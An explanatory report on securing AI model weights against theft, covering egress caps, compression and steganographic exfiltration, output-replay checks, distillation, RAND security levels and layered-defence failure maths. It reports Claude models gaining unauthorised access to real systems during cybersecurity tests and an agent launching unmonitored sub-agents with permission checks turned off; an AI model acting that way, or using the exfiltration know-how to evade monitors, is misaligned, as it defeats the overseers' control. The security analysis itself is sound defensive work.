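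The company can also compress its outputs, which lets it lower the cap. Greenblatt proposed keeping a copy of a weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, on each side of the boundary. Both copies predict the strong model's next token, and only the information needed to correct their predictions has to cross. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested this kind of compression on real chatbot conversations. A small open model, Mistral-7B, shrank the text to 18 per cent of its original size, and add-ons trained for particular topics brought this down to 9 per cent. The common compression program gzip shrinks benchmarks such as Wikipedia to about 33 per cent. At 9 per cent, a terabyte of daily text becomes 90 GB, which would fit under the 100 GB cap in the example.

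Compressing the output further means changing the text. When the researchers prompted a model to rewrite its answers to maths and coding problems as briefly as possible, the result was about 3 per cent of the original size. In their most extreme scheme, a small model outside the boundary sends the large one ten yes-or-no questions and uses the replies to revise its own answer, so only ten bits have to leave. This closed 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. The researchers say the scheme is not ready for production.

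Images, sound and video make the problem much worse. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models the theft of a system similar to GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. It assumes the thief controls 200,000 of the service's 100 million daily accounts and can use a tenth of the data those accounts receive. The table applies the formula to these assumptions.

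| What each account receives per day | Stolen data per day | Time to steal, uncompressed | Time to steal, compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of audio | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 23 TB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

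These times are close to a worst case, since 200,000 accounts is the most that Brown and colleagues thought could escape suspicion. The differences between the rows matter more than the exact values. A company that sells video cannot put a tight cap on its total traffic, but it can keep the language model on separate servers and let only text pass from them to the machines that make the pictures and sound. This works as long as separate models produce the video, because a single model that generated video directly would need a high-bandwidth connection of its own.

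### How small can a thief make the file?

Companies already compress models to half or a quarter of their original size to run them more cheaply. They can't go much further, because the compressed model has to work well and run fast. A thief can compress the model more, because the stolen file doesn't have to work when it arrives, as long as the thief can repair it with some further training.

Brown and colleagues tested how much this helps. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which they call 16-fold compression although it is closer to 14-fold. They then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of its original training data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent, the original model scored 56.5 and the compressed and retrained one 54.9. At 0.58 bits per weight, the score was still 48.4. Randomly chosen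 weights given the same training scored no better than guessing, so the ability must have come from the compressed weights.

A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse. At 1.5 bits per weight its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5, and even at 3 bits it reached only 65.5. But its repair used 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the smaller model's used, so the worse result may reflect the shorter repair more than the model's size. A state that had stolen a frontier model could run a much longer repair.

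The paper's highest compression figures are less well supported. It suggests that Llama-3-70B might withstand 160-fold compression, to 0.1 bits per weight, because the restored weights stayed very close to the originals, but the researchers didn't run the compressed model to see whether it still worked. Their measurements do suggest that larger models' weights lose less accuracy when compressed. If the same is true of the models' abilities, limits on outgoing data would protect frontier models less. The tenfold compression in the earlier example is therefore a reasonable planning figure, but a cautious company would also check whether its cap would still work at 30-fold or 100-fold.

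The compression factor also depends on how many bits per weight the company already uses. If it stores the model at 8 bits per weight, compressing to 1.15 bits shrinks the file only sevenfold. The thief also has to compress the weights on the hacked servers before sending them out, which takes computing power and might attract attention. The paper's model of theft leaves out both of these difficulties.

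A cap on outgoing data can become less protective even if the limit stays the same. The hardware may enforce a limit of 100 GB a day for years, while new compression research reduces the number of days a thief needs to extract the weights.

Brown and colleagues also tested three ways to make the weights harder to steal or easier to trace. Extra training that made the weights look more random made them only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. Another defence regularly rearranges the weights in a way that leaves the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Buck Shlegeris had proposed this in 2023, along with a way for thieves to undo it by converting each piece to a standard form. In the tests, the researchers could recover a single layer quickly, but the whole model was much harder to recover.

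The researchers' preferred defence was a forensic watermark, a hidden 128-bit label in the weights that records which server a copy came from and when. It took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and was still fully readable after fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, but a company could use it to identify a circulating model as its own and find where the leak occurred. The researchers did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it, and repairing a heavily compressed model might involve hundreds of times more training than their test did.

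### Replaying outputs to find hidden data

The gap between 20 days and 2,000 days in the example depends on how much stolen data a thief can hide in ordinary answers. Hiding a message inside innocent-looking data is called steganography. Karvonen proposed a perplexity filter, in which a second language model flags text to which it assigns a low probability. This would catch weights sent as long strings of digits, but it would probably miss data hidden in natural-sounding text, where each choice of word stands for a few bits.

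Rinberg and colleagues developed a stricter check, which tests whether the model would really have produced that exact text. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one using pseudo-random numbers. The numbers come from a starting value called a seed. The same model with the same prompt and seed should therefore pick the same tokens again. The check has three steps:

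1. The company's API server logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed.
2. A separate verification server runs a random sample of them through a trusted copy of the model.
3. If the tokens differ by more than chance would explain, the security team investigates.

Replays don't match perfectly even when nobody has interfered, because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run. In the experiments, this left more than one plausible choice for about 2 per cent of tokens. A thief can hide data in these choices. If there are two plausible tokens at each of these positions, each choice carries one bit, an average of 0.02 bits per token over the whole text. A free choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would carry almost 17 bits.

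The researchers tested the check on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited a thief to less than 0.5 per cent of the answers' data capacity, which slows a theft more than 200-fold. At 0.5 per cent of the 100 GB daily cap, a thief could take half a gigabyte a day, so stealing the 2 TB model would take 4,000 days, or 400 with tenfold compression.

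The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10^-2, or one in a hundred, but its introduction gives 10^-2 per cent, or one in ten thousand. A million checks of honest output could produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate, which a security team could hardly investigate, compared with about 100 at the second.

Verifying an answer is faster than generating it, because the server already has the complete answer and can check all the tokens in a single pass instead of producing them one by one. It also only has to check a sample. Cryptographic proofs that a model ran correctly would give stronger guarantees, but for models on the scale of LLaMA-2 they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

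The result assumes that the verification server and the logs are trustworthy, even though the thief controls the servers that run the model. It also assumes that the thief cannot predict which answers the company will check, and that there is no side channel, such as information encoded in the timing of the answers. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much more a thief could hide by choosing prompts that produce an unusual number of uncertain tokens. The check also doesn't help if the model's software reveals the weights when it runs correctly, because the replay would then match.

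On its own, the check also only detects hidden data without stopping it. A company could hold back each answer until it passed, but it would then have to check every answer, and customers would wait longer. The researchers say the method can't stand alone as a defence. But it works well with a cap, because a thief has to send data either slowly enough to pass the check or fast enough to be noticed, and the cap limits how much gets out before the company reacts.

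### Ways around the boundary

A cap on outgoing data does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. Greenblatt's design therefore includes searching and scanning everyone who leaves, but Greenblatt admits that a storage device without metal might still get through.

A cap also limits only the connections it is installed on. A data centre has connections for customers, maintenance, backups and monitoring, and a mistake in any of them can let data out without a limit. The 38 terabytes that Microsoft exposed in 2023 were accessible through a badly configured cloud storage token. A cap on the servers that run a model would not slow down anyone downloading a copy of the model from such a storage account.

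Even a cap that works as intended may be applied in the wrong place. Suppose a company limits each of its 10,000 servers to 100 GB a day but does not limit their total. A thief who controls all of them can send out a different ten-thousandth of a 2 TB model from each and finish in about three minutes. Similarly, if a company runs its model in five data centres, each with its own cap of 100 GB a day, a thief inside all five needs 4 days instead of 20.

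Limits on outgoing data do not protect small secrets. A LoRA adapter, a set of extra weights that customises a model for a particular purpose, may be only 10 to 200 megabytes. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate that a team of about 20 people using AI tools sends out around 0.7 GB a day. At that rate, an adapter could be sent out in about 20 minutes to 7 hours, and an encryption key would take no noticeable time. Redwood Research adds that attackers who control the data centre could run the model unmonitored on the company's own chips, without moving the weights.

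### Buying the outputs instead

A rival can imitate a model without taking its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The US agencies say this was probably done with the Chinese government's knowledge, and they describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

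An egress limit is almost useless against this because so little data is involved. Ten billion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, come to 40 GB. The 100 GB cap would let that through in less than half a day, and a real campaign can spread it over months. Replaying the outputs doesn't help either, because the answers are exactly what the model should have produced and so pass the check.

Defences against distillation concentrate on identifying who is sending the queries. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend watching for signs such as new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. This is difficult because the companies doing the distilling reportedly share premium subscriptions among teams of developers and route requests through several providers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". The agencies therefore want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to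 compare what they see. They also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training, although honest customers who came under suspicion would get worse answers too.

Tight caps on outgoing data might make distillation slightly harder as a side effect. To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. That reasoning is valuable training material, and the agencies list extracting it among distillers' more advanced techniques.

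Distillation gives an imitator less than stealing the weights would. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the original, and the imitator has to pay for its own training. Because distillation learns from the model's outputs, abilities the model refuses to use are harder to copy, whereas someone with the weights can remove the refusals. For a commercial rival that wants better coding or reasoning, however, an imitation may be good enough, and even a perfect cap on outgoing data would leave that option open. The agencies say that distillation gives companies significantly shorter development times and lower costs.

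### Training on several sites

In practice, limits on outgoing data are hardest to reconcile with the company's own work. A developer that needs more chips than one building can hold may want to train a model at several sites at once. Commonly, each site processes different data and calculates a gradient, a list with one proposed adjustment for every weight. The sites then combine their gradients and continue training from the same updated weights.

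A gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so sending one takes about as much data as sending the model. Sending a 2 TB gradient under the 100 GB daily cap would take 20 days. If the sites combined their results every ten seconds, they would need a connection more than 100,000 times faster than the cap allows, and a thief could use that connection to move the whole model out in seconds. To stay under the cap, the sites would have to compress the gradients by the same factor.

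The SL5 draft resolves the conflict in favour of security. Each Weight Enclave must fit inside one building, and enclaves in different buildings may not have a direct network connection. Anything too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across sites infeasible or require methods very different from today's. They mention one speculative possibility, a form of reinforcement learning in which couriers carry the gradients between sites once a day. A three-month training run would then have about 90 exchanges, whereas ordinary training might have many thousands.

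A less drastic option would be to treat all the sites as one enclave, with fast encrypted links between them and a cap only on connections to the outside world. Thieves who got past the encryption on a link between sites would then face no cap on how much data they could take. The draft does not settle whether such links are safe, and it asks for ideas about training without them. Couriers would create a different weakness, because guards who should stop anyone leaving with a disk full of weights would have to let some people do so every day.

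## What does a layered security programme for weights contain?

A cap on outgoing data slows the theft of weights, but this helps only if somebody notices the theft and stops it before the whole file has been copied out. A security programme therefore combines preventive controls, which block an attack before it succeeds; detective controls, which reveal an attack in progress; and responsive controls, which contain it. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses this division to describe how the company protects its weights.

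Once a theft has begun, detection and response save the weights only if

D + R < T

Here D is the time until somebody notices the theft, R is the time it then takes to cut the thief off, and T is the time the theft takes. For the 2 TB model behind a 100 GB daily cap, T was 20 days, or 2 days with tenfold compression. A company that needs a week to notice has time to stop the uncompressed theft but not the compressed one.

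### How RAND's benchmarks grow

RAND's benchmarks are cumulative, so a company aiming for SL3 also has to implement everything in SL1 and SL2. SL1 is largely ordinary good practice using commercial products. RAND advises companies at that stage against building their own security tools, which are more likely to add new flaws than to fix known ones.

SL2 applies the industry's best practices everywhere. The weights may be stored only on servers, never on laptops, and the company tracks every copy. RAND considers it critical to centralise all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on this. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

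The table shows some of the main additions at each level.

| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | Servers only, with copies tracked | Central management, dedicated devices | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output rate | Completely isolated network, except for production use |
| Access to weights | Hardware security keys | Restricted software interfaces, approval by several people | Specialised hardware for all external interfaces | Supervised physical access for everyone |
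| Monitoring | Logs of all sensitive interactions | Automated anomaly detection, manual checks, decoy systems | Hardware protection for the logs | Routine rigorous device inspections |
| Suppliers | Review of their security | Software inventory, suppliers about as secure as the company | Source-code audits for hardware | In-house products or an extremely reliable source |
| Staff | Regular training and drills | Insider threat programme | Occasional integrity tests | Personal protection for those handling sensitive material |
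| Testing | External reviews | Elite outside team with access to design and code | Attempts to steal the weights | Active search for crucial unknown flaws |
| Independent layers | No number given | 2 | 4 | 8 |

From SL3 on, the company has to assume that attackers have access or abilities it doesn't expect. They may be insiders, hold zero-days, or have studied the system for longer than its developers did. The main defence at SL3 is to shrink the attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could reach and try to exploit. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that "the attack surface is the vulnerability" when the attacker is persistent.

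Even authorised staff should not be able to open the weights file. Instead, they send requests to a small, simple program that handles the weights and returns results. The program should use as little outside code as possible and must make the weights difficult to copy. This limits what an insider can do with the weights, and what a hacker can do after taking over a researcher's account. SL3 also requires two independent security layers, so that one unexpected flaw is not enough for a theft. In practice, though, the layers may be less independent than they look.

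At SL4, the company stops relying on software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. An attacker who takes over a machine may be able to switch off a software limit on output, but not one built into separate hardware. Hardware protection for the monitoring logs makes it harder for an intruder to erase the evidence. The company also uses confidential computing, where it is available, and bans electronic devices near the machines that store the weights. RAND asks for four independent layers because state attackers may have many zero-days.

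SL5 moves all weights except the copies in production use onto a completely isolated network. Its rules on data transfer should prevent even people with approved access from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Nobody may keep an alternative way to recover an encryption key. The company also has to accept outages, because staff may not connect an outside device to find the fault when an isolated system fails. The 2026 draft SL5 standard turns this outline into detailed requirements.

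The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but argued heatedly about limits on output. Some thought these limits would be extremely useful and barely disrupt legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to it. The experts also agreed more about which measures belong in each benchmark than about which contribute most to security, so a company with a limited budget can't use the lists to set its priorities. RAND generally advises making the controls at one level work well before investing in the next.

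### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced more than 100 new security controls accompanying the release of Claude Opus 4. The February 2026 report describes ten notable ones. Several work against more than one kind of attack, but the table lists each under the kind it does most to counter.

| Kind of attack | Control | How it obstructs the attacker |
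|---|---|---|
| Using stolen logins | Hardware security keys | The key works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture a usable login |
| | Device authorisation | Only approved company-managed devices can log in to systems that contain weights |
| | Network source policies | Sensitive operations fail if the request comes from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials |
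| | Short privileged sessions | Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour |
| Running malware on staff devices | Binary allowlisting | Only software that the company has approved in advance can run |
| Gaining wider access | Two-party control | A second employee has to approve access to the weights |
| | Network segmentation | Barriers between systems keep a break-in from spreading to more sensitive ones |
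| Moving the weights out | Egress bandwidth controls | Limits on transfer rates make a large theft slower and easier to detect |
| | Cloud storage restrictions | Technical rules stop anyone writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter |
| All of these | Centralised monitoring | Software searches the combined logs for suspicious patterns |

In the two-party control described in the 2025 report, an employee who needs the weights authenticates with a physical key and gives a reason, and a second person has to authorise the request at that moment. The permission expires automatically. Fewer people therefore have access at any one time, which helps with detection because the security team has fewer sessions to watch.

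To set the limits for its egress controls, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, and that knowledge also improved its ability to detect attacks. In 2025 the company described these controls as more experimental than the others. It hoped eventually to set the limits low enough to make it very difficult for a thief to take the weights before being detected.

Allowlisting is weaker than the February description suggests. That description says it can block unauthorised code "regardless of how it arrives on the system", but an attacker who exploits a flaw in an approved program doesn't need to start a new one. The 2025 report says only that allowlisting, together with other software on staff devices, blocks "less sophisticated malware".

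None of the ten deals mainly with buildings or suppliers. Anthropic's six categories of threat include physical and supply chain attacks, but the 2025 report covers the defences against them more briefly. The physical measures include office security, guest management and secure destruction of storage media. Anthropic guards against corrupted software and equipment by scanning the outside code it uses, verifying software packages and buying hardware from a restricted list of vendors. Changes to its most sensitive code need cryptographic signatures, and some need additional reviews.

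The protection these controls give depends on details that Anthropic has mostly kept private, such as the size of the egress limit and how many people can bypass a control. In 2025 the company listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, so some bypasses existed at that time.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists weight security among the measures that can block harmful actions by the company's own models. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), finds the same ten controls as in February, but with redacted caveats on six of them. Anthropic does not say which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large the gap in a given control is, though the redactions may well be sensible, since a public list of weaknesses would help attackers.

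According to the commentary, the August report also gives three reasons why theft may become harder to prevent. Anthropic is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. AI abilities are improving faster than defences. And as the company restricts other ways to access or copy its models, for example through stricter customer checks and measures against distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

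The intended level of protection has not changed and still does not cover attacks by the most capable states. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a model called Model 2 that it does not plan to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) considers the existing precautions inadequate for Model 2 and writes that its theft would be extremely bad.

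### The hardening effort of 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, explains that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that existing access controls and monitoring weren't built for.

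Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that stays in place even when nobody needs it, so a thief who takes over such an account doesn't have to request access. The company also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so a connection that everyone has overlooked stays closed until somebody deliberately opens it.

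Internal services now have to verify each other's identity before they communicate, which makes it harder for an intruder on one server to pose as another service. Anthropic also retired old infrastructure and expanded its monitoring of individual machines.

For this work, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

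The effort still missed an important area, the security of test environments. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Someone had mistakenly left an outside evaluator's test environment connected to the internet. Nobody stole any weights, and Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents. But the company admits it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment, where it needed several.

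Anthropic has since added a classifier, an AI system that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, so it performs all three jobs.

### Following a stolen login

Suppose an attacker wants the weights of a company with these ten controls and starts by sending an engineer a phishing email that links to a copy of the company's login page. The engineer types in a password, but the hardware key does not work with the fake site, so the attacker can't log in and the attack should end there. If the engineer reports the email, the security team can warn everyone else.

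A more skilled attacker waits until the engineer has logged in to the real site and then steals the session token, a piece of data that shows a server that the user has already logged in. The hardware key can't stop the attacker from using this token. However, the attacker's computer is neither an approved device nor on an approved network, so the servers should reject its requests. The monitoring software can also flag these rejections, for example when one account appears to be in use from two places at once.

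The attacker can avoid both checks by working through the engineer's own laptop. Allowlisting should stop ordinary malware from running on it, but a zero-day in an approved program, such as the web browser, might bypass it. The attacker's requests would then come from the right account, device and network, so hardware keys, device authorisation and network source policies would not block them.

If the engineer has no standing access to the weights, the attacker has to request it, and the colleague who reviews the request may not look closely at a plausible reason. Anthropic has found this problem when its coding agents ask employees to approve certain commands. In the February report, it describes these reviews as weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly everything employees see is harmless. Someone who has approved hundreds of genuine requests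 for the weights may be no more alert, although a quick call to the engineer would expose the fraud.

If the colleague approves, the attacker has access for a limited time. Storage restrictions should prevent a direct copy to an outside cloud account, and the egress limit slows other transfers. A privileged session would expire every hour, which is 480 times during a 20-day theft and 48 times during a 2-day one. The attacker would therefore have to stay hidden on the laptop throughout, or plant a program on a server to keep sending data without the engineer's login.

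By this stage, the engineer and the colleague have probably missed their chance to notice the attack. Detection depends mainly on the security staff who monitor outgoing traffic and server behaviour. If they find the planted program, cancelling the engineer's login will not be enough, because the program may keep running without it. They also have to isolate the server and check what else the attacker has changed.

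### An insider and a corrupted update

An engineer who works with the weights and decides to steal them already has most of the access an outside hacker would have to gain, including a genuine security key and laptop and a connection to the right network. Segmentation doesn't help much, because the engineer already works inside the sensitive part of the network. Two-party control may also fail, even when the approver is careful, because the engineer can request access for a real task and copy the file while doing it.

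That leaves the storage restrictions, the egress limit and monitoring. Misuse is harder to detect here than with a stolen account, which may show unusual activity, because a thief whose normal work involves reading the weights can look much like an honest colleague. Anthropic's current protections do not aim to stop insiders with this kind of access. RAND's SL3 benchmark adds measures that would help, including fewer authorised people, interfaces that make copying difficult, and a way for staff to report security risks, since colleagues may notice a change in someone's behaviour that does not appear in the logs.

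An AI agent that works with an employee's permissions can be in a similar position. thezvi and the commentary on the August report both describe a case at Anthropic in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not monitoring the employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents, also unmonitored, with their permission checks turned off. People found out because one of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs, apparently by mistake. An agent that quietly copied files would not have drawn attention like this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks, but its monitoring still does not cover all use of the sensitive clusters.

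Attackers could also break into a software supplier and add a backdoor to an update for a program that runs on the company's model servers. They don't need a login, so the controls on keys, devices and sessions don't apply. No employee requests access to the weights, so there is nothing for a second person to approve. Allowlisting on staff laptops doesn't protect a server, and even on a laptop it might accept an update from an approved supplier.

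This attack requires different controls. Package verification can catch an update that someone altered in transit, but it may accept one that came from the supplier with a backdoor already inside, as happened with SolarWinds. Code scanning may reveal a known flaw but miss a carefully hidden new one.

Once the update is running next to the weights, the best remaining defence is probably the default block on outgoing traffic. The backdoor can't easily contact the attackers unless it finds a permitted connection, and repeated attempts to reach an unknown address should trigger an alert. If the attackers instead hide the data in normal answers to customers, the egress limit still applies. The first person to notice the backdoor may work for the supplier or for another of its customers, so the company needs an accurate software inventory to find every affected machine quickly.

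Of the ten controls, only storage restrictions, egress limits and monitoring give much protection on all three paths, and they don't take effect until the attacker can already read the weights. A company that judged its security by how hard it is to steal a login could have excellent protection on the first path and very little on the other two.

### People, buildings and response

Some of the staff and buildings involved belong to other companies. A cloud provider's technicians can reach machines that the developer's staff may never see, and outside contractors may need access to the developer's tools. Anthropic's 2025 report requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, approval for access, audit logs and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. RAND requires guarded data centres from SL2 and, from SL3, regular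 searches for unauthorised devices, which can find devices that software can't detect, such as a camera pointed at a keyboard.

Contractors can also create routes into a developer's systems that the main security programme overlooks. In April 2026, workers at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key. According to the commentary on the August report, the key gave them access to models including Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. They did not get any weights or customer data. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

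In the earlier formula, R was 90 minutes but D may have been as long as two weeks. That delay is tolerable for a stolen API key, because cancelling the key ends the access. But if the contractors had been taking compressed weights within the 100 GB cap, they would have finished in two days, and even an instant response on day 14 would have been too late to stop them. A company with a fast response team may therefore gain more from noticing attacks earlier than from making the team faster.

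Response also takes staff and preparation. RAND's SL2 benchmark requires written procedures, funding for rapid response and qualified people on duty at all times. When Anthropic introduced its new controls in May 2025, 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security and related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent that its standard anticipated. If a theft succeeds, the response has to extend beyond the company, because other people may be exposed to the model without its safeguards. Anthropic's (2026) June proposal for AI legislation includes unauthorised exfiltration of a powerful model's weights in its definition of a "critical safety incident".

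The staff on duty also need the authority to act. The safest response to a suspicious transfer may be to disconnect a service that millions of customers are using, possibly in the middle of the night and on incomplete evidence. If the security team first has to persuade a product manager, the time this takes adds to D + R. Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, the security team has the power to refuse compromises that other parts of the company want, and the company puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. The experts disagreed most about measures like these, which reduce productivity and change how a company works.

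## When do several layers help, and when do they fail together?

Suppose a company puts two security layers around its weights, each layer lets 10 per cent of attacks through, and a thief has to get past both. Multiplying the two figures gives the correct success rate, 1 per cent, only if the layers fail independently. Under the same assumptions, the eight layers that RAND asks for at SL5 would let through one attack in a hundred million.

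This calculation is correct only if the layers fail independently, so that an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. This is rarely true of real attacks, because a team that can defeat one layer is probably good at defeating others, and two layers may run on the same software or have the same administrator. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for several controls failing at once because they share a weakness or dependency.

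### Some attacks are harder to stop than others

The mathematics comes from N-version programming, an attempt to make software more reliable that The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) traces back to 1978. Several teams separately write a program for the same job, all the programs run at once, and a majority vote decides the result. Engineers hoped that teams working apart would make different mistakes.

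Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that keeping the teams apart does not make their programs fail independently. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. If 30 per cent of all the programmers who might do the job would get a particular input wrong, two programs from separate teams have a 9 per cent chance of both failing on it. Averaging over all inputs gives a simple formula:

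P(both fail) = m² + v

Here m is the average failure rate, and v is its variance, which measures how much the rate differs between inputs. Multiplying the two programs' average failure rates gives only m². Unless every input is equally hard, v is above zero and the programs fail together more often than that.

The same formula applies to security layers, with attacks in place of inputs. Suppose one attack in ten comes from a well-equipped state team and has a 0.8 probability of getting past each layer, while the other attacks have a probability of 0.022. Each layer still lets through 10 per cent of attacks on average, but both layers fail in about 6.4 per cent of cases (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.022²). Of this, m² contributes 1 percentage point and v contributes 5.4.

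The table extends the example to the numbers of layers that RAND asks for at SL3, SL4 and SL5.

| Layers | Attacks that succeed if failures are independent | Attacks that succeed in the example | Attacks by the state team that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 1% | 6.4% | 64% |
| 4 (SL4) | 0.01% | 4.1% | 41% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.000001% | 1.7% | 17% |

Extra layers still help in the example, but far less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. A company could easily miss this if it tested its layers only against ordinary phishing and common malware. It would find that each layer fails about 2 per cent of the time and might conclude that two together fail once in 2,000 attacks, even though the state team would get through nearly two times out of three.

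### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how much difficulty varies in practice. Knight and Leveson tested this directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program, for a simple anti-missile system, had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor.

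Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used a different set for each, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed in less than 1 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

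About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true at a computer's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other students' programs. Two security products from different companies may therefore share flaws, even if neither company copied from the other.

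The experiment led to a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students argued that the programming had been too casual and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. One of these critics, John Kelly, had worked on a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that the NASA experiment used a process close to the critics' own and also found that failures were not independent.

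The critics also cited a UCLA study in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson reply that this study never tested how often the programs failed together. Two programs can have different faults, in unrelated parts of the code, and still fail on the same input. Their reply is one side's account of the dispute, but the NASA result strongly supports it.

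Redundancy reduced failures in both experiments. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed in 0.07 per cent of cases on average, and groups of three that voted failed in 0.004 per cent, a rate about 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut the rate by a factor of more than 600. In the NASA experiment, the failure rate fell 30-fold, from 0.6 to 0.02 per cent.

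The Shape of Code reports that people are trying the technique again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program. A developer could, for example, run two versions of the small program that controls access to the weights and refuse any request that either version rejects. But if the same AI model wrote both, they might well contain the same mistakes.

### How nuclear engineers count shared causes

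Nuclear safety engineers have the same problem with backup equipment such as emergency pumps and generators. Their simplest tool, the beta-factor model, divides each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those with a cause that disables all the similar components, such as a mistake that maintenance staff repeat on every pump. If Q is the probability that one component fails and β is the proportion of its failures that have a shared cause, then for two components:

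P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β) × Q)² + β × Q

For two security layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time, with a β of 0.1, this gives a 1.8 per cent chance that both fail. Adding two more layers of the same kind lowers the chance of total failure only to about 1.0 per cent, because the shared cause still disables all four. Keeping four layers and reducing β to 0.01 would lower it to about 0.1 per cent.

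Shared causes matter even more when the layers are good. If each layer fails in only one attack in 1,000, two independent layers would both fail in one attack in a million. With a β of 0.1, both fail in about one in 10,000, and nearly all of those failures have a shared cause.

More detailed versions, such as the alpha-factor model, distinguish causes that disable two components, three components or all of them. They need more data, which the nuclear industry can take from decades of records on pumps, valves and generators at many plants. Weight security has no comparable records, so any β for it is a guess. β might be much higher than 0.1, because equipment failures are accidental, while a thief deliberately looks for a weakness that several layers share. The earlier example with the state team corresponds to a β of about 0.63.

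To show by testing that two layers fail together less than once in a million attacks, a company would have to run millions of realistic attacks. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the levels of reliability that life-critical software needs.

### Layers with different weaknesses

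Independence isn't the best possible result. Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes programs that all do the same job, whereas security layers can do quite different ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the formula for two different systems that both try to detect the same attack:

P(both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + cov

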